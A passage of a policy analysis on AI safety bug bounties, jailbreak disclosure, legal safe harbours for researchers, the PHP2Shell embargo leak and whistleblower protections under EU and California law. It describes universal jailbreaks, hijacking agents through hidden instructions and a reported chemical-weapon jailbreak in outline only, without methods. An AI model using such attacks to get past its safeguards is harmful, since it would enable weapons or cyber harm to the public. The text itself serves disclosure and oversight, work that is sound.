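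A bounty's results also depend on how the company counts attempts and successes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later round in which an answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards. Anthropic's researchers left participants out of the attack total if the filters had refused 5% or fewer of their queries, because some of them might have been using their free access for something other than red-teaming. A company that reported every query would make its safeguards look better tested than they were.

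A bounty that rewards only universal jailbreaks can also exclude flaws that turn out to matter. In June 2026 the US government responded to a jailbreak. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, noted that Anthropic classed it as potentially narrow and maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Claude Mythos. If Anthropic was right, its bounty does not reward the kind of jailbreak that alarmed officials. Focusing on universal jailbreaks is still reasonable, because an attacker planning a weapon needs answers to many questions, but a narrow jailbreak could be enough for someone who needs help with a single step.

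Some developers also pay for attacks through contests. In October 2026, Gray Swan opened one with $300,000 in prizes for hijacking agents through hidden instructions (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the start-up Reflection AI funded the prizes. A contest focuses attention on one problem for a few weeks, at a cost the company knows in advance. It cannot replace a standing bounty, because someone who finds a flaw after the contest closes has nowhere to claim a reward.

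### The case against today's safety bounties

The Effective Altruism Forum post argues that existing safety bounties are too narrow and not ambitious enough. Its main evidence is OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which had rewarded only six findings. The average payout over the previous three months was $250, the programme's minimum. The post dates the programme to July 2025, but OpenAI opened it to the public only in March 2026, so these results reflect about three months of public testing rather than almost a year.

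The author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. Other possibilities are that too few researchers know about the bounty, or that OpenAI reads its terms narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI does not publish which reports it rejected or why. Robustness alone is hard to reconcile with the 2026 contest in which attackers hijacked agents from several developers thousands of times. Those attackers worked in a simulation under looser rules, so OpenAI's terms may explain at least part of the difference.

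One of those terms requires an attack that hijacks a user's agent to work at least 50% of the time. The post calls this far too high. Suppose a criminal plants instructions on a web page, and they hijack 5% of the 10,000 agents that read it. The criminal now controls 500 agents, but the flaw falls well short of the threshold. OpenAI has a reason to want reliable attacks, since its engineers must reproduce a flaw to tell whether they have fixed it. The post also quotes terms under which OpenAI accepts less reliable attacks if the impact is high and the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke.

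A fairer rule would require researchers to report the number of attempts as well as successes. Ten successes in 200 attempts are good evidence of a real flaw, even though the attack fails 95% of the time. The company could then base the reward on the harm an attacker could do at that success rate.

The post also objects to closed entry. Both biology programmes ask about applicants' experience, which keeps out people who have talent but no record. Kahn's article describes one such person, a lawyer from Melbourne who happened to be good at tricking models and was the best performer in Gray Swan's original contest.

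Anthropic said it started with invited researchers so that it could refine its process and give them prompt, useful feedback. A stronger reason, when the flaw concerns weapons, is that anyone who has found a universal jailbreak has something a terrorist would want, and the company can deal with that person much more easily if it knows who they are. A non-disclosure agreement discourages researchers from publishing a flaw before it is fixed. It also protects the test questions, from which an attacker could learn what knowledge the company considers most dangerous.

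These reasons justify vetting people before they see dangerous material, but the first stage could still be open to anyone. The post suggests a trial environment containing no secrets, where newcomers could show their skill before signing an agreement. Anthropic has already used test questions that would not be dangerous to reveal, and its public challenge attracted hundreds of people. A company could hold an open qualifying round with harmless questions and invite the best performers to work on the real ones.

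Secrecy about the results is harder to defend. A company could publish how many universal jailbreaks it paid for and how long each took to find and fix, without describing any of them. Even if it doesn't, the AI Office should be able to learn this. Under the Code, a signatory must use what it learns from monitoring to decide whether to update its report on the model. It must also reassess its safety framework if it has good reason to believe the framework no longer works, for example because its safeguards have become much less effective. Officials could ask for a list of the jailbreaks a company paid for and check whether it reconsidered its report or framework after each one.

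OpenAI's changes in July addressed some of the criticism. The biology bounty no longer ends after about three months, the prize has doubled, and researchers may receive smaller awards for partial success. Researchers must still apply to take part and accept a non-disclosure agreement.

### What a hunter can expect to earn

Most people who try for a $50,000 prize will earn nothing. Suppose a capable researcher has a 2% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in 100 hours of work. The expected reward is $1,000, or $10 an hour. After 50 such attempts, or 5,000 hours, the researcher would still have a 36% chance of never having won.

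Partial awards and a wider scope can improve these odds, as the following invented figures show.

| Terms of the bounty | Expected reward for 100 hours | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of a $50,000 prize | $1,000 | $10.00 |
| The same, plus a 15% chance of a $5,000 partial award | $1,750 | $17.50 |
| Both, plus a 10% chance of $10,000 for a different flaw that a wider scope would cover | $2,750 | $27.50 |

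If the three chances are independent, the last set of terms gives the researcher about a 25% chance of earning something, compared with 2% at the start. The company could offer the same hourly return by raising only the main prize, to $137,500, but 98% of attempts would still go unpaid. Smaller awards are therefore a better way to keep ordinary researchers interested. The company also learns about weaknesses that somebody else might later combine into a complete jailbreak. But researchers can plan around partial awards only if they know when they will get one. OpenAI grants them at its discretion, and Anthropic grades answers with an internal scale, so publishing a few examples of past awards would help.

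An exceptional attacker could expect to earn far more. Someone as skilled as the AI Security Institute's expert, with an even chance of winning $50,000 in seven hours, could expect about $3,600 an hour. High prizes with strict conditions therefore attract a few people who have good reason to think they are among the best, and offer little to everyone else. That may suit a company looking for one very difficult jailbreak, but it is less suitable for finding the unexpected problems that Measure 3.5 is meant to reveal, because those may come from people with no particular skill at attacking models.

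Actual payouts have also been low for most participants. The $55,000 from Anthropic's public challenge averages about $162 for each of the 339 people who took part. Many hunters also work for enjoyment or reputation, but a non-disclosure agreement removes much of the reputational benefit, because a researcher can tell a future employer about taking part but not about the jailbreak. Companies that insist on secrecy will probably have to pay more for the same effort.

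### The flood of AI-written reports

Language models have made it easy to write convincing reports of bugs that do not exist. In March 2026, Google warned of a surge in AI-generated reports, including some about hallucinated bugs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). On 1 October it stopped accepting most new reports to its open-source bug bounty, which had paid rewards of between $100 and $31,337 since 2022. Google blamed a large rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (quoted in Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). It plans to redesign the programme and give an update in early 2027.

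The chipmaker Intel, the software project curl and HackerOne have suspended paid programmes, as Google has, according to *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026). Intel's programme had paid up to $150,000.

The cost comes from paying staff to check reports. At Sophos's historical rate, staff read about five reports for every valid one. If large numbers of machine-written reports cut the valid share to 2%, they would have to read 50. At an hour per report, identifying a valid flaw would take 50 hours instead of five, and a serious flaw might sit in the queue while staff checked false reports. A company that pays bounties only for valid reports still bears this cost, while a person who sends hundreds of automated reports risks almost nothing.

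Garland notes that AI also finds real flaws, including more than 1,000 in the Linux operating system. A ban on AI-assisted reports would therefore exclude useful ones. A month after Google's suspension, OpenAI instead raised its rewards and began to pay extra for high-quality reports, such as those with a reliable demonstration that helps engineers develop a fix. Its engineers also use the company's own models to find flaws, reproduce them and test repairs. Such a system could help sort outside reports too, though a company that finds the easy flaws first will have fewer left to pay outsiders for.

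Jailbreak bounties should be easier to protect from this problem. A company can run a submitted jailbreak against its test questions and have another model grade the answers, as Anthropic already does, and made-up jailbreaks will fail. People would still need to check the apparent successes, since a grading model can make mistakes, but they wouldn't have to read hundreds of plausible reports of flaws that don't exist. Reports of hijacked agents could go through similar automated tests in a simulated browser. This weakens one of the arguments for closed programmes, because a company could accept attempts from the public without having staff read each one.

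A legal duty to run a bounty would have to allow for such floods, because requiring every developer to keep a public programme open at all times could leave security staff reviewing worthless reports. The Code avoids this by calling for security bounties only "as appropriate" and by allowing substitutes. Google's suspension does not by itself conflict with Appendix 4.5, because the suspended programme covered open-source code and the company's other bounties, including the one for AI, remain open. But a company that closed the bounty for its public-facing systems should have to explain what replaced it and when it expects to reopen it.

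There could also be too few hunters to support a wider duty. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack frontier models, because testing agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. His company has had to work hard to keep its community at about 15,000, including by offering beginner-friendly challenges and training certificates. If every developer had to run its own bounty, they would compete for many of the same people, and companies with small prizes might comply without attracting skilled hunters.

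Regulators could therefore ask for a shared programme with common tests, which smaller developers could join instead of running their own. To rule out programmes that exist in name only, they could also require each company to cover every danger for which it relies on its safeguards, publish a scale of partial awards, and disclose each year how many reports it received, how many it paid for and how long repairs took. These conditions would prevent a company from leaving cyber jailbreaks out of every bounty and then citing the absence of reports as evidence that its safeguards work. Companies could still demand working demonstrations, or pause submissions when too many arrive at once.

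## What happens when an outsider reports a flaw uninvited?

Suppose a doctoral student with an ordinary paid account finds a way to make a model help with cyberattacks. Nobody asked her to look, and she has not joined a bounty programme or signed anything. If she had found a security flaw in a web browser, she could report it through a process that researchers and software companies have used for decades. With an AI model, she may struggle to find anyone who will take the report, and she has probably broken the company's terms of service just by testing.

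### From discovery to publication

The student first has to find the right contact. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting routes. Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Google's users can give an answer a thumbs-down or fill in a form about illegal content, but neither option lets them explain how a jailbreak works.

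The company should then acknowledge the report. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. One case can't show how often companies ignore such reports, but he and Gleave suggest that companies may stay silent because a written record that they knew of a danger could later help someone sue them for negligence.

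If staff do read the report, they have to judge whether the flaw is real and how serious it is. They need to know which version of the model the student used and whether she reached it through the website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most forms have a field for the model's name but none for these details. The forms in the *FLARE-AI* survey ranged from seven fields, for OpenAI's security bounty, to 53, for a database run by the American research organisation MITRE. Adding fields gives engineers more of the information they need but discourages people from reporting.

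Developers usually grade the severity of a reported flaw themselves, often by criteria they don't publish, and they have a reason to grade low because a serious jailbreak is embarrassing. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. He and Barton-Cooper write that even with his contacts, companies listen but dispute the severity of a finding and decide alone when to fix it. Anthropic has since published a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, which should make severity grades for at least those jailbreaks easier to compare.

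The last steps are repair and publication. In software, the finder usually keeps the details private for about 90 days and then publishes them. Nine of the 12 systems in the *FLARE-AI* survey allow public disclosure, but only three let reporters remain anonymous. Only two of the forms include a question about whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, even though staff need to know this to decide what to fix first.

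### Where the software routine fits badly

Suppose the student's method works in 5% of attempts. An engineer who tries it 20 times has a 36% chance of never seeing it work, and might dismiss the report as false. Checking a repair takes even more attempts, because the method would have to fail 59 times in a row to bring the chance of missing a remaining flaw below 5%.

A standard report could prevent some of these misunderstandings. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper with 34 authors, proposes one. According to Longpre and Appel (2025) in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, it records the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates, along with tags that help staff set priorities. When the flaw lies in a model's answers, the report should also state how often the bad answer appears, so that the engineer would know that 20 attempts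 were too few.

It is also harder to tell when a company has fixed a model. Google argues that jailbreaks are unsuited to a disclosure programme because they need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. OpenAI's experience with its recent models supports both sides, since its engineers stopped particular attacks completely and testers then found new ones. Companies can therefore accept reports and fix the flaws they describe, but a researcher who waits for a permanent fix may never publish.

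Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, divides flaws into two groups. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* treats a flaw as a security vulnerability if nearly everyone agrees it is undesirable, attackers could soon use it to do real harm, and a specific fix is feasible. Transluce tells developers about these flaws before it tells the public. Universal jailbreaks belong to this group, but most problems with a model's behaviour belong to the other. This seems sensible, because secrecy does little to help users if a model habitually flatters them and nobody knows how to stop it.

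If the student's jailbreak also works on other companies' models, she has to fill in a different form for each company. The 34 authors want a Disclosure Coordination Center to receive reports and pass them on. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that organisations could subscribe by tag, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged with its Llama 3.3 model.

FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool released in July 2026, could do part of this job. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Even possessing evidence of such material can be illegal, so the tool directs anyone reporting it to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report. Everyone else answers at least six questions and can then download the report or send it to several developers, agencies and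 databases at once.

FLARE-AI's creators consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and several organisations have committed to receiving its reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop it, as did the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated software disclosures since 1988. But there is no evidence yet that FLARE-AI gets flaws fixed sooner, and it does not format reports for regulators such as the AI Office.

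### What the Code promises, and to whom

Appendix 4.5 of the Code of Practice calls for secure channels through which third parties can report security issues. It is grouped with the measures against theft and unauthorised access, so a signatory could reasonably read it as covering network vulnerabilities but not jailbreaks. Measure 3.5 includes channels for reports about a model's behaviour, but only as an optional example.

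Measure 3.5 gives stronger protection to the independent external evaluators whom signatories must let test a released model. Signatories must not take "any legal or technical retaliation" against them for testing the model or publishing what they find. Technical retaliation presumably includes closing a tester's account. In the version reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the protection depends on five conditions:

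1. Evaluators do not deliberately disrupt the model's availability, unless the company has expressly allowed it.
2. They do not deliberately access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in breach of EU law. If they come across such data, they collect only what they need, do not spread it, and delete it as soon as the law allows.
3. They do not deliberately do anything with the model that would seriously endanger the public.
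4. They do not use their findings to threaten the company, its users or others in the supply chain. Publishing under a policy and timetable agreed in advance does not count as a threat.
5. They follow the company's public procedure for responsible disclosure.

That procedure must prevent the company from delaying or blocking publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is "exceptionally necessary". The Code gives the example of a disclosure that would materially increase the systemic risk.

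This limit is much shorter than the 90 days common in software, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can usually meet it because it doesn't have to wait for customers to install a fix. A jailbreak for biological weapons plainly qualifies for the exception while it still works, but almost any serious finding might also qualify if the company describes the danger broadly enough. The AI Office could prevent this by expecting companies to publish a summary without the method, since knowing that a safeguard failed rarely helps an attacker as much as knowing how.

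The student probably gets none of this protection. Signatories publish criteria, consider applications and select their evaluators. The ban on retaliation then refers to "the independent external evaluators", which most naturally means the people they selected. She could argue for a wider reading, because signatories are asked to interpret the Code's provisions in light of their purpose, but that argument is untested and the company would have far more lawyers.

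The protection also excludes contractors who depend financially on the developer, because they are not independent. Meta has not signed the Code, so people who test its models cannot rely on Measure 3.5. A signatory need not appoint evaluators for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer", so there may be nobody to protect. A company's promise also does not bind prosecutors or other companies. Employees have separate legal protection for some kinds of report.

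OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, yet their biology bounties bind participants to non-disclosure agreements with no end date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that these agreements don't clearly allow a participant to warn another developer whose model has the same flaw. If participants count as independent external evaluators, the agreements seem hard to reconcile with the 30-day limit. If they don't, a company can avoid the limit by steering capable testers into its bounty. The AI Office should decide whether participants count as such evaluators.

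### Legal risks and safe harbours

The student's most immediate risk is losing her account. Companies' terms of service generally forbid users to bypass safeguards, whatever their reasons. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney did so most often, and repeatedly suspended an artist who had tested its image generator for plagiarism. The researchers withheld most of the other cases to protect the people involved, so outsiders cannot check how common such suspensions were.

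A lawsuit is less likely but would be much more costly. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows companies to sue people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they were given. It is unclear how this applies to someone who types unusual requests into a public chatbot. But when The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's testing of its models amounted to hacking.

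Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act creates another risk because it forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted work. Researchers asked for an exemption to study generative AI. The US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, largely because it thought the obstacles came from companies' control of their platforms rather than from Section 1201. That view may reassure researchers, but a company could still bring a claim under Section 1201.

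Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy does not prevent civil lawsuits, and it may not cover someone who studies whether a model gives dangerous advice, because that research doesn't necessarily involve a computer's security. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*).

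The 2024 paper proposed that developers make two voluntary promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who followed its disclosure policy, would treat their work as authorised under computer-misuse law, and would waive conflicting terms of service. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend their accounts and would offer a transparent appeal if it did. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, protect users' privacy and keep the details confidential for an agreed period. The company could not be the sole judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith, as Anthropic and Meta were under their policies at the time.

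Companies have a reasonable objection to the technical promise. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 partly because it could ban people who got past the model's first safeguards, and to the company, a researcher collecting weapons instructions looks much like a terrorist doing the same. An appeal after a suspension would protect the researcher without weakening the ban, but the suspension could still interrupt months of work. Longpre and colleagues also suggest that universities and other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for their accounts. That should work for the student if her university joins, but not for an amateur.

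Developers have adopted parts of these proposals. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 paper, although the safe harbour's scope was somewhat ambiguous, according to the paper. In January 2026 HackerOne published a safe harbour for AI research. Clients that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith work and to support researchers if someone else does. Under its general disclosure policy, Anthropic accepts that researchers may publish vulnerabilities but asks them to coordinate the timing.

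Anthropic went further in the summer of 2026 by opening an unpaid channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Access to the model had been suspended as a result of the US government's response to a reported jailbreak. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can use the channel without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish after agreeing the timing, and tell other affected developers. The student can report her jailbreak there if it works on Fable 5. A comparable biological jailbreak would still have to go through the closed bounty, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to political pressure rather than to the severity of the danger.

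Public bodies have mostly offered advice. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute have suggested principles for programmes that receive reports of bypassed safeguards, according to Professional Security. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, Disclose.io (2026) examined ten US state bills on frontier AI and found that none contained a safe harbour for AI-assisted security research.

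### The PHP leak

Details of a flaw can leak early even when there is an agreed embargo. In October 2026, two critical flaws in PHP, which became known as PHP2Shell, leaked while its security team was preparing to fix them. PHP, a programming language, runs on about 70% of the websites whose server language is known, according to Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. The better documented flaw let an attacker run code on a vulnerable server without logging in.

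On 20 October a user of the forum Hacker News revealed that the flaws existed and gave their identification numbers. The post soon disappeared, but screenshots spread, and the security company watchTowr publicly confirmed the flaws. The PHP team brought its release forward by a day, to 21 October. In *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, Daubois (2026) blamed several people "who chose not to wait". The forum user later said they had not known about the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

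Gooding (2026), in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*, reported that the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, also accused the software company Chainguard of breaking the embargo. Chainguard had shipped fixes to its own customers early. Its chief executive said that reports of attacks justified this, but Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argued that those reports did not hold up. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dated the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October. If that is right, some attackers knew about the flaws three days before the forum post, and secrecy was mainly keeping the information from defenders.

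Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Arghire reported mass activity soon after the fixes came out. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. It is hard to tell, because the shutdowns may have prevented the damage that would have shown they were needed.

The embargo lasted weeks at most, but the delay before it was far longer. An audit found one of the flaws in 2024, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). Nobody then knew how to use it to take over a server, and every proposed fix risked breaking something else. The security team made decisions by consensus and feared choosing the wrong fix, so work repeatedly stalled until a review by AI companies raised the alarm in August 2026. The PHP Foundation called the delay "a structural failure" and asked companies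 that rely on PHP to pay for its security, according to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026).

Like that one, many AI flaws will at first have uncertain severity and no fix that everyone likes. A publication deadline such as the Code's 30 business days would stop a company from debating the options for two years. But when a jailbreak works on several companies' models, each has to keep it secret, and the first to deploy a fix may reveal the jailbreak to everyone else, as Chainguard's early release could have done. Developers can update models on their own servers within hours, so a coordinator could keep a shared embargo much shorter than PHP's. The coordinator should also announce in advance, as the PHP team did, that it will publish early if the details leak. None of this helps with a model that people have already downloaded, because the developer cannot force them to update it.

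### More reports than repairs

AI companies also report flaws to others uninvited. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic uses its models to search widely used software for vulnerabilities and keeps a public ledger of what they find. The ledger shows that Anthropic has reported more flaws to the software's maintainers than are marked as fixed.

Part of the gap may come from recent reports, or from repairs that nobody has recorded. But a model can produce reports far faster than volunteers can read them, and from each report until the repair, somebody besides the maintainer knows about the flaw. If Anthropic published every flaw after 90 days, repaired or not, it could expose users to attacks, but if it waited indefinitely, maintainers would have less reason to hurry. A better approach is to send the most dangerous flaws first, with tested repairs, and hold back the rest until the maintainers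 can handle them.

Reports of flaws in AI models could pile up in the same way. FAR.AI's automated tools found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four frontier models it tested. A frontier developer has far less excuse than a volunteer for letting reports pile up, since it can hire staff and use its own models to sort them.

### Does the Cyber Resilience Act reach AI models?

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 makes some of this compulsory for products with digital elements, which include most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers must publish a contact address for reports, adopt a policy on coordinated disclosure and fix vulnerabilities without delay. Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability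 in their product.

An AI app that customers install on a phone or laptop is such a product. The Act also covers remote processing that the manufacturer designed and the product needs to function, so it probably covers the model behind the app. A model that customers use only through a website or a programming interface is more likely to count as a service, which the Act generally leaves out. The Act also excludes free open-source models unless someone supplies them commercially.

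Even where the Act covers a model, it may not cover the flaw, because it defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. Hidden instructions that make an AI agent leak its user's files fit that definition well, but a jailbreak that extracts advice on growing a pathogen fits poorly, because the attacker has not compromised the product or its user.

| Rule | Who must follow it | Reports it covers | What the reporter gets |
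|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice, Appendix 4.5 | Signatories | Security issues | A secure channel |
| Code of Practice, Measure 3.5 | Signatories | Findings of independent external evaluators | No retaliation; a delay of at most 30 business days, with exceptions |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Vulnerabilities in the product | A contact address and a disclosure policy, from December 2027 |
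| Britain's product security law | Makers of consumer devices that connect to the internet | Security problems in the device | A contact, and stated times for acknowledgement and updates |

Since April 2024, the British law has entitled anyone who finds a flaw in a smart doorbell to know when the manufacturer will reply. No rule in the table clearly gives the student the same right for her jailbreak. The EU could close much of this gap with two changes to the Code. Appendix 4.5 could require secure channels to accept reports of serious jailbreaks, and Measure 3.5 could protect anyone who meets its five conditions, including people the company did not choose. Companies would receive more poor reports, but they could still reject those without threatening the senders.

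## Which employees does the law protect when they report a danger?

The doctoral student risks losing her account and perhaps being sued, while an employee who reports the same flaw risks losing a job. Whether the law protects the employee depends on what they report, who they report it to and where they work. An employee who tells the authorities that a company has broken the law usually has some protection, but one who reports only that a model is dangerous often has none.

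In a June 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower law did not protect them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains how American law leaves people in this position. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings about danger, but only from government employees. Federal protections for private-sector workers mostly concern particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and most state laws cover only reports of lawbreaking. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned the government.

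California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, also covers only reports of lawbreaking. It protects any employee who reports a breach of federal, state or local law to a government agency or inside the company. LawAI, a legal research institute, pointed out that a special law for AI staff would therefore be largely redundant unless it also covered dangers that break no law.

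Lawmakers can directly protect employees who report a danger. They can also make it illegal for a company to hide or neglect a danger, so that an employee who reports it is protected for reporting a breach of the law. California has done some of each, while the EU relies mainly on the second approach.

### Is Measure 8.3 a duty?

Measure 8.3 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) says signatories "will promote a healthy risk culture" and take appropriate measures to ensure that the people responsible for systemic risks handle them in a reasoned and balanced way. It then lists seven indicators of such a culture, including the yearly reminder and the ban on retaliation. Because "and/or" joins the indicators, the duty is to promote a healthy culture, and the reminder and the ban are only signs of it.

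Other parts of the Code support this reading. Measure 8.1, on who in the company is responsible for risk, presumes that a signatory has complied if it does everything on a list. Measure 8.3 contains no such presumption, so a company can't prove compliance by completing the seven items either. When the drafters wanted a firm ban on retaliation, they wrote one in Measure 3.5, which protects outside evaluators. Signatories therefore commit more firmly to not punishing outside evaluators than to not punishing their own employees.

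The list still matters as evidence, because a company that dismissed an engineer for writing to the AI Office would struggle to persuade officials that its risk culture was healthy. The item on retaliation is also broad. It covers anyone who learned the information through work for the signatory, including contractors, and it counts lawsuits, bad appraisals and a hostile workplace as retaliation. The information must concern a systemic risk but need not reveal a breach of any law. If the item were binding, it would protect more people than California's law does. It is less clear whether the item covers disclosures to the press, because it refers to "publishing or providing information" to competent authorities, and a company could argue that a newspaper is not one.

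The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, examines how to interpret the part of the Code that contains Measure 8.3. It describes the duty in that measure as promoting a healthy risk culture and taking appropriate measures. The study concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification, and provides a detailed checklist only for that measure. Signatories therefore have more guidance on which executive should oversee risk than on how to run a whistleblower channel.

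### Article 87 and the Whistleblower Directive

A recital in the Code, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, confirms that Measure 8.3 does not change employees' existing legal protection. That protection comes from the Whistleblower Directive, which Article 87 of the AI Act applies to reports of "infringements of this Regulation" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*).

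To be protected, an employee must report a breach of the EU AI Act, not just a danger. With the most capable models, a danger is often also a breach, because Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. A company that finds a serious danger and does nothing about it has probably broken the law. An engineer has a weaker case if the company studied the danger carefully, judged it acceptable and told the AI Office so, and the engineer just disagrees.

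The Directive protects employees whose reports turn out to be wrong, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true at the time. It covers breaches that are very likely to happen as well as those that already have, so an employee can report a danger before a model is released.

The Directive protects employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers, according to a guide by Koivula and Koch. It also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel, but staff may go straight to an authority. Their right to go public is narrower and applies mainly when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent or obvious. A non-disclosure agreement does not override these rights. If a company dismisses someone who has made a report, it must prove it had other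 reasons.

The largest gap in the Directive's protection against retaliation is geographic. The protection applies to people whose contracts come under EU law, according to *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports staff at AI companies. Leading Western developers do much of their research in the United States and Britain, so the Directive may not protect a researcher in San Francisco who ran a dangerous test, even if it protects a sales manager in Paris.

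The Directive did not automatically cover reports of AI Act breaches until 2 August 2026 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Before then, some staff could rely on it if the same conduct also broke EU rules on product safety, privacy or consumer protection.

### How the AI Office's tool handles anonymity

The AI Office opened its whistleblower tool in November 2025. Anyone with a professional connection to a model provider can use it, including contractors, shareholders and board members. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox through which officials can ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is. Officials cannot do this with an anonymous letter, which is often too vague to investigate.

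According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, three staff members receive the reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. Pingen writes that the Office has seven working days to confirm receipt, 14 to decide whether the matter falls within its powers, and three months, or six in exceptional cases, to give feedback. The Initiative thinks the arrangements look strong but cannot verify how they work in practice. It also advised the Office on the tool's policies, so its assessment is not independent.

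People outside the EU can also use the tool, but they get confidentiality without the Directive's protection against retaliation. Even good software cannot keep a whistleblower anonymous if only four people saw the test result in the report. To stay anonymous, a whistleblower would need to leave out details that could identify them, which may make the report less convincing.

Members of the public have a separate complaints tool, but they must give their names and can complain only about AI systems, not models, according to Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*.

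The tool meets much of what the Code's chairs asked for in July 2025. They wanted a dedicated channel with anonymous communication and the same rights as national channels, including response times, options for going public and clarity about trade secrets. The tool now provides anonymity and response times. A researcher sending the Office a confidential test result would still want plain guidance on trade secrets, since the company's first legal threat is likely to concern them. The chairs also wanted the Office to publicise the channel to potential users, and those who most need to hear about it work in California.

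### What SB 53 protects

The protections that SB 53 adds to California's Labor Code took effect on 1 January 2026, according to CalMatters (2025). They build on section 1102.5, which still covers every employee. They go further than that section, but only for "covered employees", whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents.

It is not yet clear how many employees SB 53 protects. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that critical safety incidents include the theft of model weights if it causes loss of property, so a court could decide that the law covers everyone who works on information security. A court could also limit coverage to the team that deals with catastrophic risks. Until a court rules, many employees will have to guess whether they are covered before they report anything.

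A covered employee may report that a developer has broken SB 53's rules, or that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public's health or safety. The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows one of these. LawAI regards this standard as friendly to whistleblowers because an employee who makes a reasonable mistake is still protected.

The definition of catastrophic risk is the harder test to meet. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and a single incident must threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion in property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

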